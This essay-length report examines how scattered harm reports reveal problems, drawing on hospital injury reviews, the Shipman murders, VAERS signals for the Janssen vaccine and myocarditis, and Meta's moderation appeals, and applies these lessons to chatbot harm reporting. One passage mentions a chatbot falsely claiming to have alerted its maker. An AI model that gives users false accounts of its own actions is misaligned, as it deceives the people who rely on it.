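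So forgetfulness and fear of punishment explain only part of the gap. In most of these cases, staff were following their own idea of harm, and more training in how to file a report would not have changed what they filed. This can happen wherever a product has well-known faults. When Allan Brooks told OpenAI that ChatGPT had harmed him, the support team replied with a general explanation of why chatbots make mistakes, much as a surgeon might attribute an infection to the normal risks of surgery. Each explanation may be true, but if staff don't record expected injuries, nobody can tell when they become more frequent than expected.

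Hospitals also did not always learn from the injuries they captured. HHS OIG had enough information on 48 of the 94 captured injuries to see what the hospital did next. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these 48, and 11 of the investigations led to changes such as staff training or closer monitoring. Their reasons for not investigating resembled their reasons for not recording an injury. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 injuries to an outside authority, and HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they had reported five.

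HHS OIG's count of injuries also depends on triggers, because nurses search the records for them before physicians do a full review. An injury that left no trace in the record would be missing from both the hospital's count and HHS OIG's. HHS OIG has recommended that federal agencies agree on common definitions of harm. The agencies have accepted the recommendation, but HHS OIG still lists it as unimplemented.

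### Death rates and avoidable deaths

Death is the one outcome that hospitals almost always record, which makes death rates an appealing system-wide metric. For more than 20 years, some experts have recommended judging a hospital by its standardized mortality ratio. Statisticians estimate how many deaths to expect given the kinds of patients the hospital treats, divide the actual number of deaths by that estimate, and multiply by 100. A ratio of 115 means 15% more deaths than expected. In 2013 the English health service used these ratios to choose 14 hospital trusts, each running one or more hospitals, for a detailed investigation of their care.

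That investigation recommended checking whether the ratios were related to bad care. Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015) did this in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*. They chose 34 trusts with ratios from across the range and drew 100 deaths at random from each. Sixty-seven experienced doctors read the records, working only at trusts they had no previous connection to. For each death they judged whether a problem in care had contributed and, if so, how likely it was that the patient would otherwise have survived the hospital stay.

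The doctors judged 123 of the 3,400 deaths (3.6%) to have been more likely than not avoidable. In trusts with a mortality ratio 10 points higher, the share of avoidable deaths was on average only 0.3 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 0.7), a difference that was not statistically significant. A second official mortality ratio gave almost the same result.

This is largely because only a small share of deaths are avoidable. In a trust where 1,000 patients die in a year, exactly as many as expected, 36 of the deaths might be avoidable. If worse care doubled that number, the total would rise to 1,036 and the ratio to 103.6. The trust would still look ordinary, because the typical spread between trusts is about 10 points and chance alone moves a count of 1,000 deaths by about 3%. The extra avoidable deaths are again diluted, even though the hospital has counted every death.

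The study is weaker evidence against mortality ratios than "no significant association" may suggest. Before it began, Hogan and colleagues had set 0.5 as the smallest association that would matter clinically, and the confidence interval includes that value. The study also compared the ratios with doctors' judgments, which were imperfect. Two doctors judging the same death agreed only moderately, scoring 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With 100 records from each trust, a typical trust had three or four avoidable deaths, and one more or fewer could easily be luck, so a review of that size can't rank hospitals either.

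Case reviews like these also can't easily show whether care is improving. The share of deaths that doctors judged avoidable was 5.2% in the 10 trusts reviewed for 2009 and 3.0% in the 24 reviewed for 2012–13. Care may have improved, but the later patients also appeared sicker, the researchers had reworded the question, and doctors may have become more reluctant to criticize one another.

Hogan and colleagues recommend reviewing individual deaths to find ways of improving care, and using mortality ratios only for conditions from which many patients die and for which good data exist. An excess of deaths from one condition is easier to see when deaths from other causes aren't in the total, and there is some evidence that narrower ratios help. Since 2007, researchers at Imperial College London have sent English hospitals monthly alerts about high death rates for any of 122 diagnoses and procedures.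 *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, which comes from the group that runs the alerts, describes them as critical in triggering the first investigation of Stafford Hospital. That investigation found severe failings in emergency care.

### The murders of Harold Shipman

In January 1986 an 81-year-old English woman with a bad chest was expecting a visit from her family doctor. That afternoon her relatives found her dead on the sofa. Sixteen years later, a public inquiry concluded that the doctor, Harold Shipman, had almost certainly killed her with an injection of diamorphine, a powerful opioid. She was his 65th victim. The inquiry confirmed 215 victims and considered another 45 probable. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) tell the woman's story, under a changed name, in *Shipman's statistical legacy*.

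A reviewer who drew her case at random would have had little reason to question it. Elderly people with chest infections do die in January, and Shipman signed many of his patients' death certificates himself. His victims were mostly older women, and each death was plausible by itself, but the number of deaths was not. Richard Baker, a professor who investigated Shipman's practice for the government, compared the death certificates Shipman had signed with those of other local doctors and found about 224 more deaths than expected among patients over 64. A year later, the inquiry examined the deaths one by one and confirmed almost exactly that number of victims over 64.

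Spiegelhalter and Best wanted to know how soon statistics could have exposed him. But anyone who checks a doctor's figures often enough will eventually see a bad run by chance. The researchers used a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which engineers adapted from quality control in wartime arms factories. It keeps a running score that rises when there are more deaths than expected and falls when there are fewer, but never goes below zero. The method raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

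In a simple version designed to detect a doubled death rate, each year's score is 0.69 times the number of deaths, minus the number expected. Suppose 10 deaths a year are expected at a doctor's practice, and the alarm goes off when the running total reaches 3. With 10 deaths, the year's score is about −3, and the running total stays at zero. With 20 deaths, the score is almost 4, which sets off the alarm within the first year. If the doctor kills five patients a year in addition to the 10 expected deaths, the score is only 0.4, and the alarm takes more than seven years.

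Under favorable assumptions, such a test could have raised the alarm about Shipman at the end of 1985, just before the woman with the bad chest died and 13 years before the police arrested him. The original analysis, *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003), gives the date as either 1985 or 1997, depending on the source of the data and on which doctors serve as the comparison. An alarm in 1997 would have come about a year before his arrest. In practice, neither alarm was possible, because nobody had data on death rates among individual family doctors' patients.

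False alarms would also have been a serious problem. When researchers at Imperial College tested the method on 1,009 family doctors for the years 1993 to 1999, it raised an alarm for Shipman and 11 others. Those 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. At the same rate, monitoring all 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would have put around 300 innocent doctors under suspicion. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore propose using the alarms only for screening, followed by a cautious investigation that starts by checking for errors in the data and differences between patients.

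Shipman is the best argument against relying on case review alone. His crimes were obvious from a count of deaths but could not be seen in any single record, the reverse of what happened in the three American hospitals. The count worked because it covered only one doctor's patients. National death rates would not have revealed the murders, and even the combined figures for a large group practice might have hidden them. Anthropic's routing error was a much milder case of the same kind, since a count for each group of servers would have exposed it. To find such harm, a reviewer has to group cases by their possible cause, which requires recording who or what handled each one before anyone has reason for suspicion.

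## Vaccines: finding a one-in-a-million injury from reports

Voluntary reports contained only four of 393 injuries in the three American hospitals. Vaccine regulators depend on similar spontaneous reports, which people choose to send in when they suspect harm. These reports were incomplete too, but in the spring of 2021 US authorities used them to find an injury that affects a few people in every million, six weeks after the first Americans received the vaccine that causes it. This was possible because the injury was very unusual and the authorities knew how many doses people had received.

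### How VAERS works

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) run the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, or VAERS. Doctors, manufacturers and members of the public can send reports. MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, explain that anyone giving COVID-19 vaccines had to report serious events that followed vaccination. The agencies also encouraged reports of any medically significant event, whether or not the vaccine had clearly caused it.

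VAERS staff code the symptoms using a standard medical dictionary so they can count different descriptions of the same problem together. For serious events they try to get the medical records, and for deaths the death certificate and any autopsy report. They need these records because many reported conditions turn out to be something else. *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Shay, Gee and colleagues, 2021) describes 79 reports of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Staff had confirmed four and were still reviewing another four.

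By April 21, 2021, VAERS had processed 13,725 reports about Johnson & Johnson's single-dose Janssen vaccine. About 97% described nothing serious, and headache was the most common symptom. Shay and colleagues concluded that the overall safety profile was consistent with the clinical trials. They also counted 17 cases of a dangerous clotting disorder that often begins with a headache. Summarizing the reports by severity or symptom would not have revealed the disorder. Even doctors who saw the patients could miss it. One 26-year-old woman went to an emergency room with a severe headache about a week after her vaccination and was sent home with paracetamol and an antihistamine.

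### Six cases in 6.86 million doses

On April 13 the CDC and FDA (2021) recommended pausing use of the vaccine. They had received six reports of a clot in the veins that drain the brain, combined with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48 whose symptoms had begun 6 to 13 days after vaccination, and one had died. With 6.86 million doses given, the reporting rate was 0.87 cases per million, according to the CDC's Shimabukuro (2021), in *Reports of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia after Janssen COVID-19 vaccine*.

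The rate rose as the CDC identified more cases. By the end of August it had identified 54 cases, or 3.83 per million doses, and by early December nine patients had died (Oliver, 2021). The later figures also include patients with low platelets and clots elsewhere in the body.

The vaccine's main clinical trial was far too small to measure a risk like this. It had 21,895 people in the vaccine group and 21,888 in the placebo group, according to *An Appraisal of the Current Scenario in Vaccine Research for COVID-19*. At 3.83 cases per million, the vaccine group had about an 8% chance of including even one case. If no cases had appeared, the rule of three would have put the upper bound on the risk at 137 per million, about 36 times the rate the CDC later found.

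The trial did include one case. Janssen's *Ad26COV2.S Vaccine* (2021), a presentation to the government's vaccine advisers, describes a healthy 25-year-old man who felt increasingly unwell from the eighth day after his injection in September 2020. He later passed out and went to the hospital, where doctors found a clot, bleeding in the brain and a low platelet count. He recovered. Extensive tests were inconclusive, and his illness had two other possible explanations, a narrowed vein in the brain and a suspected infection. A woman in the placebo group also had a clot in the same veins, though with normal platelets, so comparing the two groups by diagnosis would have shown one case in each.

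His case became much easier to interpret in April 2021, when a stored blood sample tested positive for an antibody that doctors were finding in other vaccinated patients. Reviewers had examined his case six months earlier without knowing what it was. To establish the risk by numbers alone, a trial would have needed about six cases in the vaccine group and none in the placebo group. At the later rate, that would have required about 1.6 million people in each group.

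Other safety studies under way that spring were also too small. The expected numbers in this table are based on the later rate of 3.83 per million.

| Source, spring 2021 | People or doses | Cases expected | Brain clots with low platelets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine group in the main trial | 21,895 | 0.08 | 1 |
| US health records that the CDC monitors | about 113,000 | 0.4 | 0 |
| South African health workers | 272,438 | 1.0 | 0 |
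| VAERS | 6.86 million | 26 | 6 |

VAERS had received fewer than a quarter of the expected cases, partly because many people had been vaccinated so recently that they hadn't yet fallen ill. It still had more cases than the other three sources combined, because it covered the whole country.

### Why so few cases were enough

Some people get a clot in the brain's veins every year without any vaccine, so Shimabukuro estimated how many cases to expect by coincidence. He used an annual rate of 0.5 to 2 per 100,000 people, an average of about 20 days since vaccination, and the 1.4 million doses given to women aged 20 to 50. This gave 0.39 to 1.58 expected cases, compared with the six reported. One of the six was 18, outside the age range, but the other five were still at least three times the expected number. Healio's *CDC advisory group says it needs more info on J&J vaccine* (2021) quotes him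 as calling the analysis "relatively crude".

The clots alone were fairly weak evidence. If the true expected number was 1.58, chance would produce five or more cases about 2% of the time, and the CDC was also watching for many other conditions. Using an age range that closely matches the patients' ages also makes the excess look larger. Across all 6.86 million doses, Shimabukuro's assumptions give between 1.9 and 7.7 coincidental clots, so six would not have been surprising.

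The low platelet counts changed this, because clots don't usually occur when a patient is short of the cells that form them. *Incidence of sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia*, a study of the whole population of Finland, found low platelet counts in 18 of 117 confirmed cases of sinus thrombosis, which is 0.18 cases of the combination per million people in any 28 days. At that rate, about 0.9 cases would have occurred by coincidence among the Americans who received the Janssen vaccine, and the chance of six or more would have been about 1 in 3,000.

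Americans had also received 182 million doses of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, which use a different technology, mRNA, and VAERS had no reports of the combination after any of them. At Janssen's reporting rate, there would have been about 160. Reports for all three vaccines came through the same system in the same months, so doctors' general reluctance to report can't easily explain the difference.

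The time between vaccination and illness also differed by no more than a week among the six patients. Five tested positive for the antibody later found in the trial participant's blood, and the sixth had not been tested. European doctors had described very similar cases after the AstraZeneca vaccine, which, like Janssen's, uses a modified adenovirus. These details made coincidence a poor explanation, whereas six reports of headaches would not have shown that the vaccine was responsible.

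The details also helped with treatment. Doctors had given four of the six women heparin, the usual drug for blood clots, but heparin can be dangerous for people with this disorder. The CDC and FDA said they recommended the pause partly so doctors would learn to recognize the disorder and treat it differently.

### A small average risk and a larger one for some women

By April 21, physicians at the two agencies had confirmed 15 cases, including clots outside the brain. The average rate was 1.9 per million doses, but MacNeil and colleagues report 7.0 for women aged 18 to 49 and 0.9 for older women. Women in their thirties had the highest rate, 11.8 per million. No man had a confirmed case after the vaccine went into general use.

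On April 23 the government's advisers voted 10–4 to resume vaccination for all adults, with a warning. They estimated that a million doses given to women aged 50 and over would prevent 2,454 hospitalizations and 394 deaths from COVID-19 within a month and cause one clotting case. For younger women, a million doses would prevent 297 hospitalizations and six deaths but cause seven clotting cases. Three of the 15 patients with clotting so far had died, so the benefit for younger women was still larger than the risk, but by much less than for older women.

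These estimates compared the Janssen vaccine with no vaccine. A 35-year-old woman who could easily get an mRNA vaccine had a safer option, and advisers who voted no wanted a stronger warning for women her age. According to *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, 2022), the case for resuming was stronger when supplies were limited, as they still were in April. Many local programs also relied on the single-dose vaccine to reach homeless people and others who might not return for a second dose.

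The pause also reduced the share of people willing to take the Janssen vaccine from 49% to 19%. This drop is a reason to confirm reports quickly, as the agencies did, but a weak reason to have kept quiet about them.

### Myocarditis in young men

The mRNA vaccines also had a rare side effect: myocarditis, or inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in young men. Doctors first noticed it in individual patients in early 2021. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) later took the myocarditis reports from VAERS in the order they arrived and asked how soon a statistical test could have identified the group at risk.

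The test compares a group's share of the reports, μ, with its share of everyone vaccinated, μ₀. It flags the group when there is strong enough evidence that μ is greater than β × μ₀, where β is a number chosen in advance. With β = 2, the threshold for a group that makes up 10% of the vaccinated is 20% of the reports.

Reports arrive one at a time, and checking after each one creates the same risk of false alarms that Spiegelhalter and Best faced with doctors' death rates. The version of the test that Dai and colleagues prefer handles this with a running score that works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that each new report will concern the group. After every report, the money is multiplied by

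1 + λ(x − βμ₀)

where x is 1 if the report concerns the group and 0 if it doesn't. The stake, λ, lies between 0 and 1, and the method adjusts it on the basis of earlier reports. In the example of the 10% group, a gambler betting the maximum multiplies the money by 1.8 when a report concerns the group and by 0.8 when it doesn't. If exactly 20% of reports concern the group, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. The evidence score is the natural logarithm of the money.

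In a fair or losing game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $290 is at most 1 in 290, however long the gambler plays. Dai and colleagues ran the test on 29 groups, one for each combination of sex and age band with recorded vaccinations. They wanted no more than a 10% chance of wrongly flagging any group, so they limited the chance for each group to 10%/29, or 1 in 290. The threshold is therefore $290, or a score of 5.67.

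Testing 29 groups requires fewer extra reports than one might expect. If half of all reports concern the 10% group, then at the maximum stake the money would typically reach $10, the threshold for testing a single group, after about 13 reports. It would reach $290, the threshold for testing 29 groups, after about 31.

With β = 2, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, 2021, after 61 myocarditis reports in total, and boys aged 12 to 17 on May 8, after 241. Few boys could have appeared in the reports earlier, because regulators authorized a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 only in May. With β = 3, the test flagged the young men on April 5, after 80 reports. The government's advisers reviewed the risk to males aged 12 to 29 in June, according to Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, so the test might have identified the right group more than two months sooner.

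That lead comes partly from hindsight. The researchers tested only myocarditis reports, but in 2021 nobody would have known to do that until someone noticed unusual patients. Searching 1,000 conditions at once would raise the threshold to $290,000. In the example above, this would increase the number of reports needed from about 31 to about 69, which is feasible for a condition with hundreds of reports but not for one with six. Even at the original $290 threshold, the test could not have flagged any group from the six clotting cases, because each report can at most double the gambler's money and reaching $290 takes at least nine reports. Doctors recognized the clotting problem from the details of the cases.

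Small groups also take longer to flag. If a group made up 1% of the vaccinated and 5% of the reports, the test would need about 380 reports to flag it. It needs 31 for the group with 10% of the vaccinated and half the reports, even though both groups are five times over-represented. A severe risk to a very small group could therefore stay hidden for a long time.

### What over-representation says about risk

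A group may be over-represented because its members are harmed more often or because they report more often. Dai and colleagues show how much of the difference can be put down to risk. Let ρ be the number of reports per case of harm in the whole population, and ρ_G the same ratio in group G. The group's over-representation is its number of reports per person divided by the average for everyone:

μ/μ₀ = (ρ_G × risk in G) / (ρ × average risk)

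The relative risk is the risk in G divided by the average risk, so

relative risk = (μ/μ₀) / (ρ_G/ρ)

If the test establishes that μ/μ₀ is at least β, and ρ_G is at most b times ρ, the relative risk is at least β/b. For example, if a group is over-represented by a factor of at least 1.75 and produces at most 1.25 times the average number of reports per case, its risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

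Under-reporting cancels out of this calculation if it affects everyone equally. If only one case in 20 is reported, the test takes longer but gives the same result. Unequal reporting between groups does distort the result. If young men with myocarditis are twice as likely as other patients to have a report filed, a flag at β = 2 guarantees only that their risk is at least average.

Nobody can determine b from the reports alone. In a second experiment, Dai and colleagues used data on US mortgage applications to simulate complaints from people refused a loan. They wanted to detect refusals of applicants with healthy finances. When these applicants were the most likely to complain, the largest value of b for any group was 1.4. It was 2.3 when everyone complained, and 2.7 when applicants in the worst financial position complained most. Assuming that b is 1.25 may therefore be optimistic.

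A high relative risk also doesn't establish that the vaccine causes myocarditis. Young men get myocarditis more often than most people, so they might be over-represented among reports even if the vaccine had no effect. To rule that out, researchers have to compare the number of cases in vaccinated young men with the number expected without the vaccine.

### Missing reports and publicity

CDC figures suggest that many cases never reach VAERS. By April 12, 2021, VAERS had three reports of clots in the brain's veins after the mRNA vaccines, all with normal platelets. If Shimabukuro's assumptions for the Janssen vaccine also held for the 182 million mRNA doses, between 50 and 200 such clots would have occurred by coincidence. The number may be lower, because many early recipients were old and these clots mostly affect younger adults. Even if there were only 25, almost nine in ten went unreported.

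Doctors were supposed to report serious events whatever the cause, but a doctor who sees no connection with a vaccine has little reason to think of VAERS. Some don't know that the patient was vaccinated. Janssen describes a 48-year-old woman who came to an emergency room after three days of feeling ill with abdominal pain. She had extensive clots and very few platelets, and her doctors learned only after further questioning that she had received the vaccine 14 days before her symptoms began.

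Publicity can change reporting quickly. Between April 12 and April 21, known cases of brain clots with low platelets doubled from 6 to 12, while doses rose by only 16%. Some of these women had probably fallen ill after the first count, but doctors had also just received an official description of what to look for. The publicity seems to have brought in real cases, since physicians confirmed each one. For vaguer symptoms, such as tiredness, news coverage could produce thousands of new reports even if no more people were tired than before.

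The European cases may have had a similar effect earlier, by making American doctors more likely to report clots after the Janssen vaccine than after an mRNA vaccine. This could explain some of the difference between the vaccines. It could explain all of it only if doctors were many times more likely to report clots after the Janssen vaccine, which is hard to believe for cases this severe.

### Why reports need a study with a denominator

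Ordinary blood clots show the limits of VAERS better than the rare disorder does. By October 4, 2021, VAERS had 2,792 unconfirmed reports of clots after the Janssen vaccine, according to the FDA. Clots in the leg or lung are common, so many of these people would have had one without the vaccine. An unknown number of other cases went unreported. VAERS has far more reports of ordinary clots than of the rare disorder, but they are weaker evidence that the vaccine was the cause.

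Trials are more informative about common injuries. Janssen's trial recorded 11 cases of deep vein thrombosis, a clot usually in the leg, in the vaccine group and three in the placebo group. With groups of equal size, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time. That just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but it is a good reason to investigate further.

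Researchers can also search a known population for every case, instead of relying on doctors to report them. The Finnish study searched national hospital registers and found two cases of brain clots with low platelets among 200,397 people within 28 days of receiving the AstraZeneca vaccine, when about 0.04 cases were expected. Two cases are good evidence of a real excess but too few to measure the risk precisely. The result is compatible with anything from about 1 to 36 cases per million.

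Even in large studies, choosing a comparison can be difficult. *Vascular thrombosis after single dose Ad26.COV2.S vaccine in healthcare workers* followed 477,234 South Africans who had received the Janssen vaccine and found 29 with various clots. The researchers took the expected clot rates from British patient records, so differences between the two countries in health or diagnosis could affect the result.

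### Reports about AI systems

Dai, Raji and colleagues propose AI reporting channels partly modeled on VAERS, which they call aggregated individual reporting. Each channel would cover one AI system, and certain patterns in the reports would require action. They argue that many complaint systems neither look for such patterns nor act on them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academics who analyzed the complaints together found worrying patterns, but as far as Dai and colleagues know, the complaints have not led to further enforcement or legislation. OpenAI's support team similarly answered Allan Brooks's messages one at a time.

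The question of who should run such a system is left open, because each choice has a serious drawback. An AI company knows when it changed its product and can fix a fault, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them secret. An outside group can publish what it finds, but it usually depends on the company for usage data and on grants for funding. A hospital that buys an AI tool falls between the two. In one example, clinicians report mistakes in the notes that an AI system writes during appointments, and the hospital looks for patterns and raises them with the vendor. The hospital knows who uses the tool and can check a note against what the clinician remembers.

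Reports of harm from public chatbots are harder to interpret than the vaccine reports. A vaccination has a known date, product and batch, whereas a chatbot user may talk to several versions over a year, sometimes without knowing that the company has changed the model. The CDC also knew how many women aged 20 to 50 had received the Janssen vaccine, while outsiders rarely know how many people of a given age use a chatbot, or for how long. Without those numbers, they can't test whether a group is over-represented in the reports. The Human Line has about as many reports of psychiatric emergencies as the test would need in the 1% group example, but it can't compare them with the makeup of each chatbot's users.

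Injuries from chatbots are also harder to recognize. A platelet count and an antibody test helped distinguish the six women from thousands of people with headaches. Psychosis has no such test, and doctors often see it in people who have never used a chatbot. A few reports of psychosis would be much weaker evidence than six reports of the clotting disorder. The evidence would be stronger if the transcripts shared something specific, such as the chatbot falsely claiming to have alerted its maker.

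People can also game a public reporting system, and AI is a subject that attracts organized campaigns. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this risk and the opposite one, that hardly anyone will report. They argue that only a working system will show how serious these problems are. Their argument is reasonable for a system that starts investigations, but a company shouldn't withdraw a model because of a raw count of reports.

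AI companies have some advantages over vaccine regulators. Their usage records could let them calculate each group's share of users far more precisely than Dai, Gradu and colleagues could for vaccines. Those researchers had to estimate the number of vaccinated young men by multiplying the share for the age band by the share for men. Groups can also be defined by something other than demographics, such as the batch of medicine people received. The same researchers suggest testing for a bad batch, and Anthropic could similarly have tested whether complaints came disproportionately from users whose requests had gone to particular servers.

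A company can also rerun the conversation that led to a report, whereas doctors can't vaccinate the same patient a thousand times to see how often a clot forms. With the user's permission and the full transcript, the company could give that conversation to the same version of the model a thousand times and count the harmful replies. It would learn how often the model responds badly to that conversation, but not how many other users have had a similar one.

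## Content moderation: what appeals reveal and hide

An appeal against a moderation decision is also a spontaneous report, but social media companies have an advantage over vaccine regulators because they make the decisions themselves. They know how many posts and accounts they removed, and they can reopen any of those cases. In the summer of 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that it was making far fewer moderation mistakes, while it was wrongly telling some users that they had broken its rules on child sexual exploitation.

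### How Meta measures its moderation

Meta counts the posts it removes and estimates prevalence, or how much of what people view breaks the rules. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), prevalence on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 was 0.07% to 0.08% for nudity and sexual activity and 0.20% to 0.21% for violent and graphic content.

A third measure, precision, is the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label samples of removed content, and that sometimes two people judge the same item and a third settles disagreements. Meta first published global figures in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which put precision for that quarter above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and about 92% on Instagram.

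For the 2025 result, Meta reported that about one in ten removals was a mistake and that fewer than one in every 1,000 pieces of content produced was removed by mistake. The second rate looks a hundred times better only because it also counts the content Meta left up. Particle's *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, an automated news summary and so a weak source, reports more than 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter.

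A company can reduce wrongful removals simply by removing less content. Meta began allowing more speech in January 2025, and in August its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that enforcement mistakes in the US had fallen by more than 75%. Prevalence should show whether more harmful content is getting through, and Meta found it stable in most categories. But prevalence depends on how reviewers label sampled content. In late 2025 the figure for nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes to changes in reviewer training and procedures.

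Precision also counts every removal equally, whether the user lost a comment or a business. Suppose a company removes 100 million items in a quarter, 10 million of them wrongly, and a new fault also wrongly bans 50,000 people. Even if each ban counts as a removal, precision falls only from 90% to 89.96%. If the company halves its other mistakes in the same quarter, precision rises to 94.7% even though the 50,000 people have lost their accounts.

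### The account suspensions of 2025

Complaints about sudden bans began to spread in early June 2025. TechCentral.ie's *Instagram users complain of massive bans* describes people who lost accounts without warning and often got no answer when they appealed. Some were accused of sharing child abuse material. Facebook also suspended many groups that month, some of them very large, including groups for Pokémon players and keyboard enthusiasts. Meta told Social Media Today that a technical error had affected "some Facebook Groups" and that it had fixed the error. It denied that there was a wider problem.

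Users who could not get Meta to restore their accounts wrote to journalists. ABC7's *Locked out of Instagram?* (2025) mentions numerous emails to a Los Angeles newsroom within a few days. By July more than 100 people had contacted the BBC, according to a report carried by RTC 89FM, and Meta had restored three "permanently" disabled accounts shortly after reporters raised them. By August, when the BBC published *Angry, confused and worried about police*, more than 500 people had written in and over 36,000 had signed a petition.

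Duncan Edmonstone, who has advanced lung cancer, lost access for 12 days to the Facebook groups where he and other patients exchanged advice. Yassmine Boussihmed lost the Instagram account she had spent five years building for her dress shop. Meta restored it after the BBC asked about her case, and suspended her personal account five minutes later. Meta didn't tell any of the users in the BBC's article which post had broken its rules.

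A former teacher from London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, lost his Instagram account in May over alleged child sexual exploitation. He appealed for a month, and the BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and confirmed the ban. At the end of July Instagram restored the account and apologized, saying he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about him, the company banned him again, from both Instagram and Facebook. Two days later it restored his Facebook account but not his Instagram account.

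The 500 messages don't show how many bans were wrong, because people who shared abuse material may also claim to be innocent. The accounts that Meta restored are better evidence, although a company may restore an account under pressure from a journalist without being sure the ban was a mistake. Ryan's case shows that a single review may not settle much, since Meta reversed its position twice.

Meta did not comment on the individual cases. In July it announced that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualized comments and imagery relating to children. Even if 98% of those removals were correct, which would be much better than Meta's average precision, 12,700 were mistakes. *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* (Schneider, 2025) documents that Meta also tightened its rules that month so that it could disable an account for liking or saving child abuse content. The change may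 have led to more bans, but it came too late to explain those in May and June.

The complaints continued into 2026. In March Meta said it would give AI a larger role in banning accounts and judging appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), an article based on New York Times reporting, reports that the petition had more than 60,000 signatures by July. A Meta spokesman said the new tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned the five accounts the Times asked about. These claims may be true, but the percentages are relative and don't show how many mistakes remain. In October Meta had to apologize for suspending the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes the suspension as one of many bans for which Meta gave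 no clear reason.

### Appeal data for 2025 and 2026

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge moderation decisions, first with the platform and then with an independent body. The European Commission announced in February 2026 that users had appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems since the law took effect. The platforms themselves reversed 30% of those decisions, or about 50 million.

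Users who are still dissatisfied can go to an out-of-court body, whose decisions are not binding. In the first half of 2025, such bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The most detailed figures come from Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin-based body that also covers YouTube, Pinterest and Threads. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when the body received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible.

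The centre issued 10,285 decisions and overturned the platforms' decisions in 9,092 of them, or 88%. In 7,378 of these cases, it ruled for the user by default, without judging the content, because the platform had failed to send the material within 30 days. In the 2,907 cases where reviewers saw the content, they overturned 1,714 of the platforms' decisions, or 59%, and upheld 1,193.

| What the user challenged | Cases reviewed | Overturned after review | Default decisions |
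|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of content | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| A decision to leave content up | over 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 |
| Suspension of an account | under 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |

Users won more than 95% of disputes over accounts if defaults count as reversals, but only about a third when reviewers could see the evidence. The number of defaults is calculated from the other figures. The one-third rate is a poor guide to the remaining cases because platforms supplied content in so few disputes. Meta did so in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over accounts.

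News coverage can easily blur this distinction. When Appeals Centre Europe published its first *Transparency Report* (2025), the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the centre had ruled for users in more than three-quarters of its decisions. It also explained that about two-thirds of those rulings were defaults, but a reader who remembers only the first number will think the platforms' judgment is much worse than the evidence shows.

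A platform that doesn't respond isn't necessarily conceding a mistake. YouTube told Courthouse News that it could not share users' data without an agreement protecting their privacy, and it began sending content after reaching one. In other cases, platforms said they couldn't find the post, or sent only the text of the user's profile. But a platform with a weak case also benefits from defaulting, because it avoids a judgment on the merits and can ignore the decision.

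People accused of sharing child abuse material can't use the centre, which doesn't take cases about such material or about hacked accounts. Its figures therefore exclude the most serious accusations in the 2025 wave.

Meta's users can also appeal to the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds through a trust. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts. The board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. The board picks cases that raise important questions, so its overturn rate would reveal little about Meta's ordinary decisions. It did not rule on a decision to permanently disable a user's account until 2026, and users still can't appeal such decisions to it.

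### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, users appeal 2% of the removals, and the platform reverses 40% of those. If the reversals are correct, at least 8,000 removals were wrong, or 0.8% of the total. The appeals don't show how many of the other 980,000 removals were wrong, which could be anywhere from none to all of them.

The total number of wrong removals depends on the share of wrongly treated users who appeal. If the platform recognizes every mistake that users appeal, the total is 8,000 divided by that share.

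| Share of wrongly treated users who appeal | Wrong removals | Share of all removals |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8,000 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 16,000 | 1.6% |
| 10% | 80,000 | 8% |
| 2% | 400,000 | 40% |

The error rate equals the overturn rate, as in the last row, only if users whose posts broke the rules are just as likely to appeal as users whose posts didn't. People with a good case probably appeal more often, so 40% probably overestimates the overall error rate, but the appeals can't show by how much.

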